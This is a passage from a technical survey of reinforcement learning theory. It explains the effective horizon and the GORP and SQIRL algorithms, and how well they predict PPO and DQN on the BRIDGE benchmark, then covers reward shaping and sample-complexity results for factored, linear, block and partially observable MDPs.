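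To build each table, a program started from the first state of the game and tried every action in every state it could reach. It then merged states that had the same screen, rewards and next states. The environments range from tens of states to tens of millions. To keep them that small, the researchers cut the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and made each action last half a second in most Atari games. The 50-step version of Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, therefore covers only 25 seconds of play. Several Atari games appear more than once with different horizons, so BRIDGE contains fewer than 155 separate games and levels.

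With a complete table, we can easily compute Q^rand, the Q-function of the random policy, which chooses all actions with equal probability. Q^rand gives the average total reward from taking an action and then playing at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q^rand plays optimally.

| Is the action with the highest Q^rand always optimal? | PPO finds an optimal policy within 5 million steps | PPO does not |
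|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77 percent of the environments with this property, but only 29 percent of the others.

The property holds for the first robot from the previous section but fails for the second. For the first robot, going is worth more than waiting even if it chooses its later moves by coin toss. The second robot should also go, but its depot gives a smaller reward. If it chooses its later moves by coin toss, going is worth only 0.085 and waiting 0.175. A robot that moves at random usually fails to reach the depot in time, and the smaller reward is not enough to make up for this.

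The 104 environments include all 33 MiniGrid worlds, which have the property automatically. Their only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so Q^rand is the probability that random play gets there. This probability is above zero exactly when the goal is still reachable, so the action with the highest Q^rand always keeps it reachable. (*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to math problems that a language model solves step by step, with a reward only for a correct answer.) Without MiniGrid, 71 of 122 environments (58 percent) have the property, which is still surprisingly many given how badly a random policy usually plays.

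The property does not guarantee fast learning. Even the hundred-step combination lock has it, because random play sometimes opens the lock after a right first action and never after a wrong one. But with two actions per step, random play after a right first action opens the lock only once in 2^99 attempts on average, so a learner has no realistic chance of noticing the difference. A useful measure must also include how many random games are needed to rank the actions correctly.

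### Search a few steps, then play at random

Laidlaw and colleagues base such a measure on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, a search depth k and a number of repetitions m, and it chooses one action at a time:

1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions. There are A^k of them.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes. In each episode it repeats the actions it has already settled on, follows the sequence, and then plays at random until the end.
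3. It averages the rewards for each sequence, settles on the first action of the best one, and moves on to the next step.

With k = 1, GORP estimates Q^rand and takes the action with the highest estimate. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give an example where this fails. A runner can take a forest trail, which is worth 0.75 whatever the runner does next, or a ridge trail, which is worth 1 if the runner then makes the correct turn and 0 otherwise. If the second turn is random, the ridge is worth 0.5 on average, so GORP chooses the forest. With k = 2, GORP tries both turns on the ridge separately, finds the one worth 1, and chooses the ridge.

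Searching one step deeper corresponds to one step of the backward calculation from the first section. Starting with Q¹ = Q^rand, each further function is

Q^(k+1)(state, action) = immediate reward + the largest Q^k-value in the next state.

A depth of k is enough if every policy that always takes an action with the highest Q^k is optimal. A depth of H is always enough, since GORP then tries every complete sequence, and some environments require it. One example is a tree lock that also gives a reward of 0.75 for a certain wrong first action. At any smaller depth, GORP leaves at least one of the lock's choices to random play, which makes the lock appear to be worth at most ½, so GORP takes the 0.75 instead. In nearly all the BRIDGE environments, however, a very small k is enough.

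Let m_k be the smallest number of repetitions with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy at depth k (or infinity if no number is enough). The effective horizon is

H_eff = min over k of [k + log_A(m_k)].

The formula comes from counting GORP's steps. GORP makes H decisions, tries A^k sequences for each, and plays m episodes of H steps for every sequence. The total is

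H × A^k × m × H = H² A^k m = H² A^(k + log_A m).

With the best choice of k and m, this is H² A^(H_eff), so H_eff replaces H in the exponent of the worst-case bound. Searching one step deeper multiplies the total by A, as does playing A times as many random games, so each adds 1 to the exponent.

The number of repetitions depends mainly on the gap Δ between the best and second-best actions according to Q^k. If rewards are never negative, m_k is at most

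6 ln(2HA^k) × Q^k V* / Δ²,

where the fraction takes its largest value over the states and actions that GORP may need to compare while playing optimally. The 1/Δ² is familiar from earlier sections, but Δ here is the gap under mostly random play, which for the first robot is 0.03 instead of 0.52.

No algorithm can do much better on every environment with the same effective horizon. To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues string together several tree locks, each H_eff steps long and with its own reward. For every algorithm, at least one such environment takes on the order of H² A^(H_eff) / H_eff steps. This bound is still worst-case, but it covers a class of environments that excludes the longest locks.

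### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

Three versions of a hundred-step tree with two actions show what makes H_eff large or small. The sparse version is the tree lock, with a single reward at the end. In the dense version, each right action earns a reward of 1 until the first mistake, and nothing after that. The delayed version gives the same total reward as the dense one, but all at the end.

The next table compares H_eff with the older effective planning window. The planning window W is the number of steps ahead a learner has to search if it ignores all later rewards. It gives a bound of H² A^W steps.

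| Rewards | H_eff | Planning window |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | about 100 | 100 |
| Dense | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed | 1 | 100 |

In the sparse version, GORP at depth 1 needs about 2^99 random games to get one success, so H_eff is about 1 + 99 = 100. In the dense version, one random game per action is enough, because a right first action earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, so GORP needs 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 steps, or 200 episodes. Delaying the rewards doesn't change this, because GORP plays every game to the end and counts the total reward. But a learner with a fixed planning window would have no rewards to compare until the last step.

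All three trees have about 2^100 states, so a bound that grows with S is useless for them. But H_eff can be large even in an environment that is easy for a learner that explores strategically. The chain lock and the tree lock both have an effective horizon of about 100, yet an optimistic learner opens the chain lock easily. H_eff therefore measures how hard an environment is for learners that explore at random, not for all learners.

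Freeway lies between these extremes. The 50-step version has three actions, and a depth of 1 is enough. The formula for m_k gives an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which corresponds to about 25,000 random games for each action at each step. GORP therefore needs at most 50² × 3^10.2, or about 180 million, steps. That is more than a hundred times as many as PPO and DQN needed, but far below the worst case of about 10^25.

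Some of the remaining excess comes from the formula. In one of the simplest MiniGrid worlds, an empty room, a similar formula gives an effective horizon of at most 8.5, or about 116 million steps. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced this bound to 1.64, or about 61,000 steps, by working backwards through the table and bounding GORP's chance of a mistake in each state. They used this more precise method in their experiments.

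### How well the bounds predict PPO and DQN

H_eff is defined as the number of samples GORP needs, on a logarithmic scale. To test whether it also predicts how other algorithms perform, Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO and DQN for five million steps on every environment in BRIDGE and recorded how many steps each needed to find an optimal policy. PPO found one in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

The next table compares these numbers with five bounds. The rank correlation is 1 if a bound puts the environments in the right order of difficulty. The median error is the typical factor by which the bound is too high or too low. The covering length is the number of episodes that random play needs to try every action in every state.

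| Predictor | PPO: rank correlation | PPO: median error | DQN: rank correlation | DQN: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, H⌈A^H/2⌉ | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10^10 | 0.15 | 5.5 × 10^10 |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10^6 | 0.27 | 3.9 × 10^6 |
| Planning window, H²A^W | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 0.58 | 8.0 × 10^4 |
| Strategic exploration, SAH | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
| Effective horizon, H²A^(H_eff) | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |
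| Steps the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The effective horizon ranks the environments by difficulty better than any other bound. For PPO, its ranking is slightly more accurate than one based on DQN's results. The bound for strategic exploration has a smaller median error but a poor correlation, so it is about the right size but doesn't identify which environments are hard. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to PPO and DQN not exploring strategically.

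These correlations cover only the environments that the algorithm solved. A separate test measured how often a threshold on each bound correctly predicted success or failure. With PPO, the effective horizon was right for 86 percent of the environments, compared with 75 percent for the planning window. Always predicting success would be right for 61 percent. With DQN, the effective horizon was right for 86 percent, but the planning window and the covering length both reached 85 percent, so the DQN result gives little reason to prefer the effective horizon.

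One reason to expect the number of samples GORP needs to be related to the number PPO needs is that PPO starts with a nearly random policy, so its first updates compare actions much as GORP does, by what happens when the rest of the episode is nearly random. Laidlaw and colleagues made this connection more precise with a variant of GORP that estimates the same kind of gradient as the simpler algorithms that PPO developed from. When a depth of 1 is enough, this variant's guarantee is nearly the same as GORP's. They also proved a similar result for a variant that resembles DQN. However, no proof covers PPO or DQN with neural networks.

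GORP itself found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the BRIDGE environments. In seven Atari games with episodes of up to half an hour, again without randomness, it scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games and higher than one of them in three more. These games are too large for a complete table, so their effective horizons are unknown, but the results suggest that GORP's success is not limited to 25-second games.

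### When the learner's own play improves

PPO also solved 15 environments where the action with the highest Q^rand is not always optimal. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a few steps of search were enough to solve these. PPO does not search, but its policy changes as it learns, so it soon stops judging early actions by their results under random play.

Karwowski and Douglas study a simplified form of this process. In each round, the learner multiplies the probability of every action by the chance that the action leads to success under the current policy, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. In the first round, the runner's probability of choosing the ridge falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the forest leads to success more often under random play. But the runner also learns which way to turn on the ridge, so the ridge always leads to success from then on. The probability of choosing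 the ridge then rises to 0.47 in the second round and 0.54 in the third. If the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the process converges to an optimal policy.

They call a policy incoherent if its choices do not fit its own later behaviour, as in the first round, when the runner avoids the ridge despite having learned which way to turn there. They suggest that incoherence explains why deep learning tends to fail when Q^rand is misleading. To test the connection, they measured incoherence after one round in 140 small, randomly generated environments. It correlated at 0.40 with how often the action with the highest Q^rand differed from the optimal one, and at 0.24 with an estimate of the effective horizon.

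The second correlation accounts for only 6 percent of the variance. Karwowski and Douglas also did not train any deep learning algorithms, so their experiment does not test whether incoherence causes PPO or DQN to fail. But it does suggest a limitation of H_eff, because GORP never revises an earlier step using what it learns about later ones, whereas the runner can recover from a bad first impression without searching any deeper.

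### Changing the rewards

Engineers often add rewards to help a learner find its way. In potential-based reward shaping, they give every state a number Φ, which is higher for more promising states, and add

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to each reward. Most of these additions cancel out over an episode, leaving only the difference between the last and first states. The learner therefore gains nothing by walking in circles.

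Shaping can make random play much more informative. In an ordinary MiniGrid world, a random game that misses the goal gets no reward. If the shaping potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, a game that ends closer to the goal gets more reward, so GORP may need far fewer games to rank the actions. H_eff then falls, even though S, A, H and the transitions have not changed. The worst-case bound, the covering length and the bound for strategic exploration do not depend on the rewards, so shaping does not change them.

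Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid worlds. Some rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal, others for opening doors or picking up objects. For PPO, the changes in the number of steps predicted using the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes, compared with 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, the planning window did better, with 0.70 against 0.35. The researchers don't explain the difference.

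The sizes of the predicted changes were less accurate. The effective horizon's predictions were off by a median factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change would have been off by only 1.3 and 1.9. Shaping usually made a modest difference, and the effective horizon often predicted a much larger one. The comparison also leaves out every world where the algorithm failed either with or without shaping, so it cannot show whether H_eff predicts when shaping turns failure into success, which would be the most useful thing for an engineer to know.

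A designer can also lower H_eff by replacing random play with a better policy. In 82 environments, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from a policy trained on human play or other game levels, and they report that H_eff accurately predicted how this changed the number of steps PPO needed. A pre-trained language model can serve as the starting policy too.

### Environments with randomness

GORP returns a fixed sequence of actions, which is of little use if chance can take the agent to a different state. It also has to revisit the same state many times to compare actions there, and in a stochastic environment with millions of states the agent may never see the same state twice. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) solve both problems with shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning (SQIRL), an algorithm that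 replaces GORP's averages with predictions from a neural network or another regression method.

With a depth of 1, SQIRL first plays m episodes at random. Each episode gives one training example, consisting of the first state, the first action and the total reward. The network learns from these examples to predict Q^rand, including for states it has not seen. SQIRL then fixes its first-step policy, which is to take the action with the highest predicted value. It plays another m episodes, using this policy for the first step and random actions afterwards, and learns a policy for the second step in the same way. It continues until it has a policy for every step.

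For a depth of k, the network first learns to predict the results of random play k − 1 steps ahead. SQIRL then works backwards in k − 1 steps, each time training the network to predict the immediate reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state.

SQIRL separates exploration from learning, so each step gives the network an ordinary supervised learning problem in which it learns from a fixed batch of examples and then predicts similar ones. In most deep reinforcement learning, the network's predictions influence which data it receives next, which makes the process very hard to analyse. The proof for SQIRL only requires a regression method that generalizes to new examples from the same source, as neural networks usually do in practice.

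The definition of the effective horizon changes slightly. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and Δ_k is the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions according to Q^k in any state, the new version is the minimum over k of k + log_A(1/Δ_k²). Up to logarithmic factors, SQIRL finds a policy within ε of the best after at most about

k 5^k H³ d A^(H_eff) / ε

steps, where d measures the complexity of the functions that the regression method can learn. The number of states does not appear, but d does, because the learner now has to generalize.

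To test SQIRL, Laidlaw and colleagues added randomness to BRIDGE. At each step, the environment had a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of the environments, an agent that followed Q^rand still got at least 95 percent of the way from the worst possible reward to the best.

| Algorithm | Environments solved, out of 155 |
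|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. Among environments that both algorithms in a pair solved, the rank correlation between the numbers of steps they needed was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO and 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, compared with 0.48 for PPO and DQN. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL did about as well as the other two, scoring higher than both in three and lower than both in two.

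This is good evidence that PPO and DQN succeed in much the same environments as an algorithm that explores only at random and looks a few steps ahead. It is less direct evidence for the effective horizon itself, because the researchers compared the algorithms with one another, not with the value the formula gives. They also tuned SQIRL for each environment by trying depths from 1 to 5 and searching for the smallest m that worked, so the step counts do not include the steps used in that search. Laidlaw and colleagues present SQIRL as a way to understand deep reinforcement learning rather than as a practical replacement for PPO.

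### The same game as a picture or a list of numbers

The effective horizon depends only on the transitions and rewards, so it is the same however the environment presents its states to the learner. The experiments with BRIDGE could not show how much this presentation matters, because each environment came with only one kind of observation. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) tested this in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* using Pharos, a software library that can present the same environment as either an image or a vector (a list of numbers that fully describes the state).

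They trained DQN on many variants of four kinds of environment. The two small ones were a plain grid and a frozen lake, which is a grid with holes to avoid. The other two had millions of states and were simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout. In Breakout, the player hits a ball with a paddle to destroy bricks. The variants differed in features such as grid size or the number of cars, and some included randomness.

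Whether the agent observed vectors or images often made a large difference, but neither was always better. On a four-by-four frozen lake without randomness, DQN averaged 0.98 out of a possible 1 with vectors and 0 with images. In one version of Breakout, it earned 50 with images and 34 with vectors. In general, DQN did better with vectors on the plain grid and with images on Freeway and Breakout. Conserva and colleagues suggest that the vectors for the two larger games are harder for a network to use because they list the positions of many objects, whereas the vector for a grid contains only two coordinates.

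They then tried to predict DQN's regret with linear models based on three measures: the effective horizon, the suboptimality gaps and the diameter. A single model for all environments explained only 9 percent of the variance, even with additional terms for the kind of environment and observation. Separate models for each kind of observation explained 30 percent for images and 60 percent for vectors. PPO's results had a correlation of 0.81 with DQN's, so the findings are probably not specific to DQN.

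The single model's term for the kind of observation adds the same amount of regret in every environment, so it could not account for images helping in some and hurting in others. The 9 percent figure partly reflects this limitation. The separate models avoid it, but the measures still left most of the variation unexplained when the learner saw images.

Models for each kind of environment gave mixed results:

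| Environment | Variance explained | Terms that were statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 96% | All three measures |
| Breakout | 92% | Suboptimality gaps and kind of observation |
| Freeway | 67% | Kind of observation |
| Plain grid | 42% | Diameter |

The frozen lake result is hard to interpret. The kind of observation was not significant there, although it decided whether DQN succeeded on the four-by-four lake. The study lists only six variants of the lake, each with two kinds of observation. If each combination counts once, the model fits five coefficients to twelve data points, so a close fit means little.

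Dubey and colleagues showed that transitions and rewards alone do not determine how hard an environment is for human players, and the study shows the same for neural networks.

Four kinds of environment are too few to establish how often representation matters more than the effective horizon. The study also used a convolutional network for images and a fully connected one for vectors, so its results don't separate the effect of the observation from that of the network. Nor are they directly comparable with the rank correlation of 0.81 in BRIDGE, because the study's models combine three measures and predict regret after a fixed number of steps, while the BRIDGE correlation is for the number of steps needed to reach an optimal policy.

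SQIRL's bound suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of results. It multiplies A^(H_eff), which depends on the game, by d, which depends on the class of functions the learner chooses from. If predicting values from images requires a much more complex class of functions than predicting them from coordinates, the learner may need far more data even though the game and its effective horizon are the same. Testing this explanation would require estimating d for the networks in the experiments, which neither study does.

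## Regular dynamics: factored, linear and hidden-state environments

SQIRL's guarantee is stronger when the value functions are simpler, and regularity in how the environment moves from state to state can keep them simple. A state may consist of many variables that each depend on only a few others. A few features may determine the probabilities of all next states, or a few hidden states may produce an enormous number of images. Theorists have worked out how much each kind of regularity helps and what the learner must know beforehand to benefit from it.

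### Twenty machines and 640 numbers

In a factored MDP, the state is a list of n variables. The next value of each variable depends only on the action and on the current values of a few variables, called its parents. Given the current state and the action, the variables change independently of one another:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | parents of 1, a) × … × Pₙ(s′ₙ | parents of n, a).

The production line from an earlier section has this form. Suppose it has 20 machines in a ring, each either working or broken, and the operator has four actions. Each machine's three parents are itself and its two neighbours. A full table has 2²⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, combinations of state and action. The factored description needs only 20 × 2³ × 4 = 640 numbers, which give the probability that each machine will work at the next step for each of the eight combinations of its parents' states and each of the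 four actions.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives an optimistic algorithm for a learner that knows the parents. Before each episode, the learner estimates the 640 numbers from the frequencies so far and multiplies the estimates for the 20 machines to get the probability of each complete next state. The paper proves that the error in the predicted value is at most the sum of the errors from the separate machines, plus terms that shrink faster. The learner can therefore add up 20 bonuses, one per machine. Each machine's bonus depends on the action and the condition of that machine's parents, and it shrinks as the learner tries that combination more often. There are only 32 such combinations per machine.

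If J is the number of combinations per variable, the regret over K episodes is of order H√(nJK), which is H√(640K) for the ring. The corresponding tabular bound, for rules that stay the same at every step, is H√(SAK). The factored bound is 81 times smaller, and it guarantees the same average loss after about 6,500 times fewer episodes. (Both bounds leave out logarithms. The factored one also has a term for the rewards, which must split into parts that each depend on few variables and that the learner sees separately.)

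Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, prove that learning about the machines in parallel cannot remove the factor n in general, even though every step shows the learner what happened to all 20 machines. They build a factored environment that contains many slot-machine problems and connect the variables so that each step gives information about only one problem. Their lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

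### When nobody has drawn the graph

Rosenberg and Mansour also give the first regret bound for a learner that does not know the parents, only a limit on how many there are. The learner starts with every possible set of parents for every variable and discards a set when adding other variables changes the estimated probabilities by more than chance would explain. For example, if machine 5 depends only on machines 4, 5 and 6, splitting the data further by the condition of machine 12 should not change the estimates. With high probability, the learner keeps the true set. It may also keep a wrong set, but only as long as that set's predictions are close to those of the true set, so keeping it does little harm.

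But the regret bound is larger by at least the number of possible parent sets. The next table shows the effect with four actions and variables that each have two values and three parents.

| Variables | Entries in the full table | Entries in the factored description | Regret bound shrinks by (parents known) | Extra factor if parents are unknown (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,096 | 320 | 3.6 | 120 |
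| 20 | 4.2 million | 640 | 81 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 5 × 10^30 | 3,200 | 4 × 10^13 | 161,700 |

A learner that has to find the graph has a worse guarantee than one that ignores the structure when there are 20 variables, but a far better one when there are 100. The comparison is rough, because the bound for unknown parents is for learning without resets. Nobody knows whether the extra factor is necessary. One very small test simulated four servers in a ring, where a failing server makes its neighbours more likely to fail and an administrator chooses which one to reboot. The learner that had to discover the dependencies did about as well as one that knew them, and both did much better than a learner that ignored them.

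Rosenberg and Mansour mention games, robots and images as natural examples, since a pixel mostly depends on the pixels around it. Such local dependence is plausible over a very short time. If the operator of the ring can act only at every fifth step, influence travels up to five machines in each direction between actions. Each machine then has 11 parents, and the number of entries grows from 640 to about 164,000. The outcomes of neighbouring machines are also no longer independent, because they share influences from the steps in between. A shared power supply, as in the earlier example, makes outcomes dependent even within one step, unless the designer includes it as a variable.

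In some problems the structure holds by construction. Chen, Hu and colleagues consider an agent whose episode ends when it runs out of any of several resources, such as fuel. The best action depends on how much of each resource is left, so the state must include the remaining amounts. With two resources at 100 levels each, a tabular learner has 10,000 times as many states, which multiplies its regret by 100. Treating the two levels as separate variables reduces that factor to about 14. How much of a resource an action uses depends on the situation and not on how much is left, so the learner can use one estimate of that amount for every level, which reduces the factor to about 1.4.

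### Mixing a few sources

A linear MDP describes each combination of state and action with a list of d numbers, its features φ(s, a). The learner knows the features. Transition probabilities and rewards are inner products of these features with unknown quantities:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ.

For example, a shop can make many different offers, each of which attracts a known mixture of d types of customer. What happens next depends only on the type of customer who comes in. An offer's features are the proportions of its mixture, and the learner has to find out what each type leads to.

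In such an environment, the Q-function of every policy π is a linear function of the features. Substituting the two formulas above into the Q-function gives:

Q^π(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ + Σ (φ(s, a) · μ(s′)) V^π(s′) = φ(s, a) · w, with w = θ + Σ μ(s′) V^π(s′).

The sums run over all next states s′. The features do not depend on s′, so they come out of the sum, however complicated V^π is. In the shop, w contains one number per type of customer. If there are two types, worth 10 and 2 on average, an offer that attracts them in proportions of 70 to 30 is worth 7.6, and one that attracts them in proportions of 20 to 80 is worth 3.6. A learner that has tried the first offer and a few others can work out the value of the second without trying it. (If only Q* is linear and the transitions are not, this argument covers the optimal policy alone, which turns out to be much less useful.)

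Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use this property in an algorithm called least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB). Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step. For each step:

1. It goes through all past episodes and computes a target for each, which is the reward at that step plus the highest estimated Q-value in the state that followed.
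2. It finds the weights w for which φ · w comes closest to these targets, by least squares with a small penalty on large weights.
3. It adds the bonus β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) to each estimate, and caps the result at H.

It then plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest estimate. The matrix Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the past data at that step. It works like a visit count for each direction in feature space. If the shop has had 100 customers of the first type and none of the second, Λ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. An offer that attracts only the first type gets a bonus of 0.1β, one that attracts only the second gets β, and the 70–30 offer gets 0.31β. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus is β/√(N + 1) after N visits to that pair, much as in the tabular case.

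LSVI-UCB's regret is of order √(d³H⁴K), up to logarithms, and does not depend on the number of states or actions. Suppose 20 features described the hundred-pixel display from an earlier section, where episodes last a hundred steps. LSVI-UCB would then need about 8 × 10^11 episodes to bring its average loss down to 1, ignoring constants, compared with 2.5 × 10^36 for a tabular learner. It only has to predict the average of the value functions it computes along the way, rather than learn the transition probabilities themselves, which would be impossible with infinitely many states.

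That first bound was too large by a factor of √(dH). A lower bound of order d√(H³K) comes from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020). He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, match it for large K with ideas familiar from the tabular case. Their algorithm gives noisy data less weight in the regression, which saves √H. It also changes its value estimates only about log K times, and the proof bounds the errors around the fixed function V* instead of covering every function the algorithm might compute, which saves √d. (An earlier published proof of the same bound contained an error. The corrected version, Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, borrows the rare updates from He and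 colleagues.)

### Who has twenty good features?

Every finite environment is a linear MDP if d can be as large as SA, so the assumption is useful only when a small d is enough. A small d is usually not enough in a deterministic environment, because each combination of state and action leads to one particular next state, and d must be at least the number of different next states. A deterministic game in which a million different screens can appear at some step needs a million features. The ring of machines has random failures, but it also generally needs about 2^20 features. A factored environment can therefore be easy to learn even when a linear representation of it needs a very large number of features.

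In an approximately linear environment, the guarantee for LSVI-UCB is useful only if the approximation is very close. Jin and colleagues show that if the true probabilities and rewards are within ζ of linear ones, the algorithm loses at most about ζdH² more per episode. With d = 20 features and H = 100 steps, keeping this extra loss below 1 requires ζ to be at most 0.000005. If ζ is 0.0005, the guarantee allows an extra loss of 100 per episode, which is the largest loss possible.

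Jin and colleagues acknowledge that linear transitions could be a strong requirement in practice. They point out that the proof only needs the average next value to be linear in the features for the value functions the algorithm computes. A deterministic game might satisfy this with far fewer than a million features. But if this linearity has to hold for every policy and every linear function, then under mild conditions the transitions must also be linear.

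In practice, features often come from a deep network that nobody designed to make transitions linear. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees from 2018 to 2025, warns that applying the linear bounds to such features can give misleading confidence. Steier proposes collecting data with a random policy, fitting linear value functions to part of it, and measuring on the rest how far each prediction is from the reward plus the predicted value of the next state. If these errors grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate. This test is sensible, but it can only find faults in states that the random policy reaches, so in a long combination lock it would miss faults near the reward.

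### Learning the features

If the learner doesn't know the features, theorists usually call the environment a low-rank MDP. A small rank is then not enough by itself to make learning efficient. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *FLAMBE*, prove this with an example that we can picture as a building with M rooms. Each episode starts in a random room with two buttons. One button leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, with no pattern across rooms. The rank is 2 because there are only two possible next states, but the learner still has to find out about each room separately. Two numbers per room and button describe the transitions, but the learner doesn't know these numbers, and they determine which button is right. If it has at most M/2 episodes, then in some such building it has at least a one in eight chance of returning a policy that falls short of the best one by 1/8 or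 more.

The learner therefore needs a restricted class of candidate features that contains the true ones. Given such a class, the paper's algorithm, also called FLAMBE, alternates between collecting data and fitting a model. It fits the model by choosing the candidate features that make the observed transitions most likely. To collect more data, it uses the model to plan policies that reach combinations of features it has rarely seen, follows them and takes a random action at the end. It ignores rewards throughout. When it stops, its model predicts transitions well under every policy, so the model can be used to plan for any reward specified later.

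The number of episodes is of order d⁷A⁹H²²/ε¹⁰, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidates. The logarithmic dependence matches supervised learning, but the bound again depends on the number of actions, and its powers are so large that it shows little more than that learning is possible with a polynomial number of episodes. Low-rank environments also satisfy a more general condition, low Bellman rank. Algorithms that rely on this condition have bounds with much smaller powers, but they are not practical to run.

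### Three places and three million screens

With twenty irrelevant on/off sensors, the robot from the first section has about three million states. If the sensor readings are fresh noise at every step, the problem is a block MDP, in which a small number of hidden states determines the transitions. Each hidden state can produce many observations, but no two hidden states produce the same one. The learner could therefore identify the hidden state from any observation if it knew the decoder, but it has to discover this function from observations to hidden states.

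It can do so because images of the same place have the same future. After "go", every image of the dock leads to images of the corridor, whatever the irrelevant sensors show. A learner that groups images by what follows them will recover the three places. The rank from the last section is at most the number of hidden states, so FLAMBE applies. A version of FLAMBE that assumes a small number of hidden sources needs on the order of d⁵A⁵H¹¹/ε³ episodes. Agarwal and colleagues also list a bound of d⁸A⁴H⁴(1/η³ + 1/ε²) for HOMER, an earlier algorithm made for block MDPs. Here d is the number of hidden states, and η describes how reliably the best policy can reach the least accessible one.

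The next table evaluates these formulas for the robot, with three hidden states, two actions, three steps, η = 0.8 and ε = 0.1. It omits constants, logarithms and the size of the decoder class, and the meaning of ε differs slightly between rows.

| Learner | Episodes with 20 irrelevant sensors | Episodes with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^34 |
| HOMER | 9 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^8 |
| FLAMBE, few hidden sources | 10^12 | 10^12 |
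| FLAMBE, general version | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |

The last column shows the advantage of learning the decoder. The number of images does not enter these bounds directly, and the extra sensors worsen only the tabular learner's guarantee. With 20 sensors, however, both versions of FLAMBE have a worse guarantee than a learner that treats every screen as new.

The class of decoders must also be limited. If any function from images to places were possible, the logarithm of the number of decoders would grow in proportion to the number of images, and the learner would gain nothing. This may have helped slow the people who played the redrawn platform games, since a player who can no longer assume that similar things look alike has to consider many more decoders.

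Real images often don't fit the definition of a block MDP. A single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Theorists have extended the block MDP to cases where the last few observations and actions together reveal the state, which would cover Breakout. Background changes are harder to handle. If a television is playing a film behind the robot, the next image depends on the current frame of the film, so that frame becomes part of the hidden state, and a thousand distinct frames turn three hidden states into three thousand.

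Requiring few hidden states is also stricter than requiring low rank. For any number M, Agarwal and colleagues construct an environment of rank 2 that needs M hidden states when modeled as a block MDP.

### When the observation leaves doubt

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), different hidden states can produce the same observation. The learner may then have to remember everything it has seen, because any part of its history could help identify the current state.

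When states are hidden, having few of them does not guarantee fast learning. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination lock with only two hidden states at each step, good and bad. The right action keeps the learner in the good state, and any wrong one moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states look identical until the last step, when the good one gives a reward of 1. The number of episodes needed therefore grows exponentially with the episode length H, as it does for the tree lock, even though the tree lock had far more states (about 2^100 for two actions and a hundred steps).

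This lock is hard because nothing the learner sees tells it about the state. Suppose instead that a light at each step is green with probability 75 percent in the good state and 25 percent in the bad state. The learner can now test the first action many times, see which choice makes green more frequent, and move on to the second. To state this generally, let O be the matrix whose columns give the probabilities of the observations in each hidden state. Liu and colleagues call an environment α-weakly revealing if, at every step,

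‖Ox‖₂ ≥ α‖x‖₂ for every vector x,

with α greater than zero. For the light, α is the difference between the two probabilities of green, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the light were always right, 0.1 if the probabilities were 55 and 45 percent, and 0 for the original lock.

The condition requires any two mixtures of states with no state in common to produce different distributions of observations. Requiring only that each pair of states look different would be too weak. Suppose one state always shows red, another always shows blue, and a third shows each half the time. Each pair looks different, but a learner that sees red and blue equally often cannot tell whether it is always in the third state or in one of the other two with equal probability.

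A closely related condition, γ-observability, compares beliefs, meaning probability distributions b and b′ over the hidden states:

‖O(b − b′)‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁.

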